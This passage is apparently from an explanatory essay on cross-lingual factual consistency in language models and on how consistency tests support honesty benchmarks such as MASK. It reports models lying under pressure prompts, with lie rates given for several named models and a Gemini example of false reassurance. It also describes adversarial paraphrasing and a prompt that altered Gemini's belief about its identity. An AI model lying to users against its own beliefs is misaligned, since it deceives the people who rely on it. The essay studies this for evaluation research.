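Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, estimated how much of the gap between languages comes from losses like this. They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge 1,500 claims in eight languages, and measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). English scored 0.046 higher than the other languages on average. The researchers attribute 0.026 of this gap to information that the models had encoded less well in other languages and 0.021 to information that was encoded but not reflected in the answer. In the worst case, Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, although a simple classifier using the model's internal activations scored 0.871 at separating true from false Arabic claims.

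Larger models can also fail to use what they have stored. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3 235B. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026. They told each model to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to work in, and then answer in the language of the question. On general facts in 13 languages, this raised accuracy by 16 points, compared with 7 points for reasoning in the language of the question. Agreement between languages rose by more than the gain in accuracy could explain.

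### Disagreement between languages in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an mParaRel consistency score for a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies of agreement between languages use BMLAMA, KLAR or their own data.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* measures how much a model's answers shift when the language of the question changes. It collects 20 answers to each question in six languages from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. It compares them using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when a model gives the same answers equally often in two languages and rises as the answers diverge. The average distance ranged from 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean.

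Some of this divergence is legitimate, because some questions have several valid answers. If a person has two occupations, a model can correctly name a different one in each language. Occupation had the highest distance of any relation, at 0.405, compared with 0.125 for capitals, which leave much less room for choice. Telling Gemma to answer an English question from the perspective of, say, a German speaker usually moved its answers toward those it gave in German. The model could therefore produce both sets of answers, and the language of the question affected which it gave.

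Training can increase agreement, but the gains may not extend to other kinds of questions. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages and used them to train two small models, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B. Before this training, OLMo answered 46.7% of the questions correctly in the nine languages with the most training text, and Qwen answered 54.2%. But OLMo got only 1.7% of facts right in every one of the 12 languages, and Qwen 5.3%.

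They compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the right answer in each language separately. DCO trains the model to give matching probabilities for the same question across languages, much like the penalty that Elazar and colleagues used for paraphrases. CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for the other languages. Their own version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages are correct. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of facts right in all 12 languages and in accuracy on KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself.

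| Method | OLMo, right in all 12 | OLMo, KLAR | Qwen, right in all 12 | Qwen, KLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +8.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

In both models, DCO produced the largest increase in the share of facts answered correctly in all 12 languages, but it did not help Qwen on KLAR, which gave no answer options. On KLAR, CM-Align worked best for OLMo, which was trained mostly on English, and GRPO worked best for the more multilingual Qwen. Even after DCO, Qwen answered only about 12% of facts correctly in all 12 languages.

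Some of the gap between languages may come from the wording of the answer options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. The gap between the two languages shrank when the scoring used the best of several paraphrases of each option.

A model can also recognise true statements about equally well in two languages but reject false ones much better in one than in the other. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements, made false versions by swapping the subject or object, and asked models to judge both kinds in eight languages. LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted 88.4% of the true statements in Korean and 85.4% in German. When the false versions had a plausible but wrong object, it rejected only 29.8% of them in Korean, compared with 58.0% in German.

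Part of this gap comes from the model's tendency to answer "true" in Korean, but it was also worse at telling true statements from these false ones in Korean. It accepted true statements 18 points more often than the false ones in Korean, compared with 43 points in German. LLaMA 3.1 does not officially support Korean.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gap, but it had written the test sentences, which gave it an advantage. Two Qwen3 models also rejected false statements well in Korean, but Qwen3-14B accepted only 21.6% of the true ones. Its high rejection rate came largely from answering "false" to most statements, similar to how mBERT's consistency in Japanese came partly from repeating a frequent word.

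## What consistency can and cannot show about honesty

mParaRel doesn't measure honesty, and Fierro and Søgaard don't claim that it does. They wanted to know how reliable the facts stored in a language model are, and they mention beliefs only in passing. But honesty tests depend on a similar kind of consistency. A tester can't catch a model contradicting its own belief without first finding out what that belief is.

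### Belief, honesty and accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define honesty separately from factual correctness. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, if that answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept that statement as true. They measure accuracy by comparing the model's belief, rather than its statement, with the facts.

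A model that believes Einstein was born in Vienna and says so is honest, but its belief is inaccurate. If it believes he was born in Ulm but writes "Vienna" to please a client, it is lying even though its belief is accurate. A model that believed he was born in Vienna but said Ulm under pressure would also count as lying, even though its statement is true.

mBERT is a poor candidate for lying. It fills a blank with the candidate it scores highest, without addressing anyone or having anything to gain from a false answer. A chatbot can be under pressure to mislead someone, but mParaRel wouldn't reveal its lies either, because all the queries are neutral. At best they reveal beliefs, and there is no pressured statement to compare those beliefs with.

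### The argument from consistency to honesty

The link between the two ideas has three premises:

1. Honesty is agreement between a statement and a belief.
2. An answer counts as a belief only if it stays the same when the question is worded differently.
3. Paraphrase consistency measures whether the answer stays the same.

If these hold, consistency is a precondition for testing honesty, but it doesn't measure honesty.

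The first premise assumes that language models have beliefs, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. They avoid the dispute by treating a sufficiently consistent answer as a belief, regardless of what happens inside the model. The other two premises face more practical objections.

### An unstable answer may hide a belief

A model can encode a fact and still answer a badly worded question about it incorrectly. Reviewers judged 16% of the mParaRel templates they saw to be wrong, so bad wording probably caused some of the inconsistent answers.

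Paraphrases written by language models can also change a question's meaning. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models reword questions and used another model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Qwen2.5-3B preserved the meaning in 65% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 99%, but Qwen3-8B did so largely by changing very little. Such near-copies barely test whether an answer is stable, though heavier rewording may change the question's meaning.

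Yu and colleagues then trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. They counted a failure only if the judge accepted the new question as equivalent to the original. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had answered 5,437 questions from one dataset correctly. A single paraphrase led to a wrong answer for about 10% of them, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26%.

Yu and colleagues interpret such failures as unstable recall rather than missing knowledge. Whether GPT-5 believes these facts depends on how much instability the definition of belief allows. If believing a fact requires giving the same answer to all five paraphrases, about a quarter of GPT-5's correct answers don't qualify, although these paraphrases were much harder than ordinary rewording.

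### A stable answer may not be a belief

A model can also be consistent without having learned anything about the subject, by repeating a frequent word. ParaRel's majority baseline does this, as does mBERT in some of its Japanese answers.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that asking a model questions is often enough to establish what it believes, as long as its answers stay the same across rephrasings. But a model that is keeping up a lie will also give the same false answer to every rephrasing. The tester then has to look at what the model says in other situations and assume that its belief is the same across them.

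That assumption can fail, because a prompt can change a belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its false claim sincere.

Even a correct answer that a model repeats every time can be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as a group of other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. This drop doesn't show whether the model went along with the group or changed its belief in response to what looked like evidence.

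Xu and colleagues found that a model's answers to related questions helped predict whether it would keep giving a correct answer after seeing misleading input. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for about eight related facts. Among questions that Qwen3 had always answered correctly, one piece of misleading input from simulated peers lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. mParaRel varies only the wording of a fact, so it does not measure whether a model also knows related facts.

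### How well consistency predicts a correct answer

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares paraphrase consistency with two other measures. One is how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The other is the paper's own measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), which puts a neutral sentence before the unchanged question. For example, a question about an EP by the singer Rosalía might follow the remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career.

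They collect 30 answers with such additions and 30 without. The score is

C3 = 1 − D,

where D measures how much the two sets of answers differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows the AUROC of each measure, averaged over 16 models. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher consistency score than an incorrect one.

| Test | Paraphrases | Same question repeated | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
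| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (longer factual texts) | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |

Paraphrasing ranked last on all six tests, even below repeating the question word for word. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to paraphrases that change the meaning. This should be less of a problem for ParaRel's English templates, because experts checked them.

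On the statistics test, paraphrase consistency was on average barely better than guessing, though scores ranged from 0.424 for Mistral Large to 0.757 for Llama 3.1 405B. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions in that test that models consistently got wrong.

However, these figures measure how well consistency predicts correct answers, not how well it identifies beliefs. If a model firmly believes something false, it will give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. Such answers lower the AUROC, but an honesty test needs to identify false beliefs as well as true ones. Paraphrase consistency could therefore be a useful check on beliefs even if it predicts correct answers poorly.

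### How MASK uses consistency

MASK contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false about the proposition. In separate conversations, the tester asks about it neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester also asks two indirect questions.

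Another language model identifies the answer given in each response, and a program compares the results. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count a lie, whatever the tested model said under pressure. One of the six scenario types skips the belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts.

This check is stricter than mParaRel's score, which gives partial credit when only some answers agree. But it uses only five questions, and three of them are the same direct question repeated. If a model answered yes or no at random, with equal odds, all five answers would still agree one time in 16, and MASK would record a belief the model doesn't have.

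Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, none newer than February 2025. The table shows some of their 2025 results as percentages. "Neither" covers the examples where the model evaded the question or had no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
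| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least often of all the models tested on MASK, but it also gave the fewest honest answers. MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. A model can therefore get a high honesty score by having few stable beliefs to contradict.

Across the 27 models tested in MASK, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. Models trained with more computation tended to know more but lie more often. They also tended to pass the belief checks more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie by MASK's definition and affects how to interpret their lower honesty scores.

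When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the correlation with honesty weakened but stayed negative. On a stricter measure, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts, removing those cases left no correlation. The results provide no evidence that larger models are more honest, but the −59.9% correlation probably overstates how much less honest they are.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both MASK's ordinary honesty score and a normalised one. The normalised score counts only cases where the testers can identify what the model knows, so that a model does not score higher for having no beliefs.

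A model that contradicts a stable belief may not be lying. MASK's scenarios imply an intention to mislead, but the test doesn't check for one. Smith and colleagues object that a model may take the scenario as fiction. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story.

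Ren and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o would admit to lying after a follow-up prompt removed the pressure to lie. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but it doesn't answer the objection about fiction, because an actor can admit afterwards that a line was untrue.

### A belief in English and a statement in Korean

Suppose a model always answers "Ulm" when a tester asks it in English where Einstein was born. The tester then asks it in Korean to write a brochure for a Viennese museum that would like to claim him, and the model writes that he was born in Vienna. The model may be lying, or it may be unable to recall the fact in Korean. Asking it neutral questions in Korean about Einstein's birthplace helps to tell which.

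| Neutral answers in Korean | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| Always Ulm | The brochure contradicts a belief the model also holds in Korean, so it may be a lie |
| Always Vienna | The brochure matches the model's belief in Korean, so there is a knowledge gap between the languages |
| Different cities | The model has no stable belief in Korean, so MASK's rule would not count a lie |

The tester should ask each question more than once in each language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers vary much more from run to run in languages with less training data.

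Contradictions between English and Korean also occur when nobody gives the model a reason to lie. In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) asked models 938 questions about Korean culture in Korean and in English translation. Llama 3.1 70B answered 15.6% correctly in Korean and 27.2% in English. It declined to answer only 0.2% of the questions in Korean, so it must have answered at least 11% of them correctly in English but wrongly in Korean. A test that treated the English answers as beliefs and the Korean ones as statements could mistake all of these wrong answers for lies.

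Llama declined to answer 40.5% of the questions in English but attempted nearly all of the same questions in Korean, which could look like bluffing. Ko and colleagues suggest that models may have learned different habits of refusal in different languages.

Other models are more accurate in Korean. HCX SEED-14B, from the South Korean company Naver, got 31.6% right in Korean and 8.5% in English. Letting it reason before answering raised the English figure to 15.3%, so it had stored some of the facts it first failed to give in English.

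A model's activations can also make it look dishonest when it isn't. Llama-3B's activations distinguished true from false Arabic claims, but its stated verdicts were close to guessing. A lie detector that looks for such mismatches might flag this as deception. But Ahmad and colleagues raised the verdicts' AUROC from 0.523 to 0.841 without changing the model's weights, by shifting and rotating the Arabic activations to line up with the English ones. This suggests that the model had mostly failed to turn what it had encoded into an answer.

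Comparing a model's beliefs with its statements within each language avoids some of these problems, but the results may still differ between languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) made this comparison for mathematical problems that may have no solution. Gemma and Qwen models stated their internal belief about solvability more faithfully in French and Greek than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B was most faithful in English. A model's honesty score in English may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty in another language, such as Korean.

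### Training a model to say it is unsure

A model can also be honest or dishonest about how certain it is. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used ParaRel and other datasets to train models to express uncertainty. They had the model answer each training question, then trained it on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Because the label depends on accuracy rather than belief, even a firmly held false belief is labelled "unsure".

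A second version, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions by consistency. The model answers each question ten times, and the program calculates the entropy of its answers,

u = −Σ p_j ln p_j,

where p_j is the share of the ten answers that give answer j. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while seven for Ulm and three for Vienna have an entropy of about 0.61. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "unsure". All ten answers respond to the same question, so this measures agreement between repeated answers rather than paraphrase consistency.

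Zhang and colleagues tested the models on subject areas of ParaRel that they had left out of training. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

| Training method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.1% | 64.1% |
| R-Tuning | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| R-Tuning-U | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Sorting by consistency worked better than sorting by accuracy for both models, although ordinary fine-tuning was best for the smaller one. R-Tuning-U has a different weakness. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, R-Tuning-U trains it to give the correct answer and add "I am sure", even though the model had never given that answer before.
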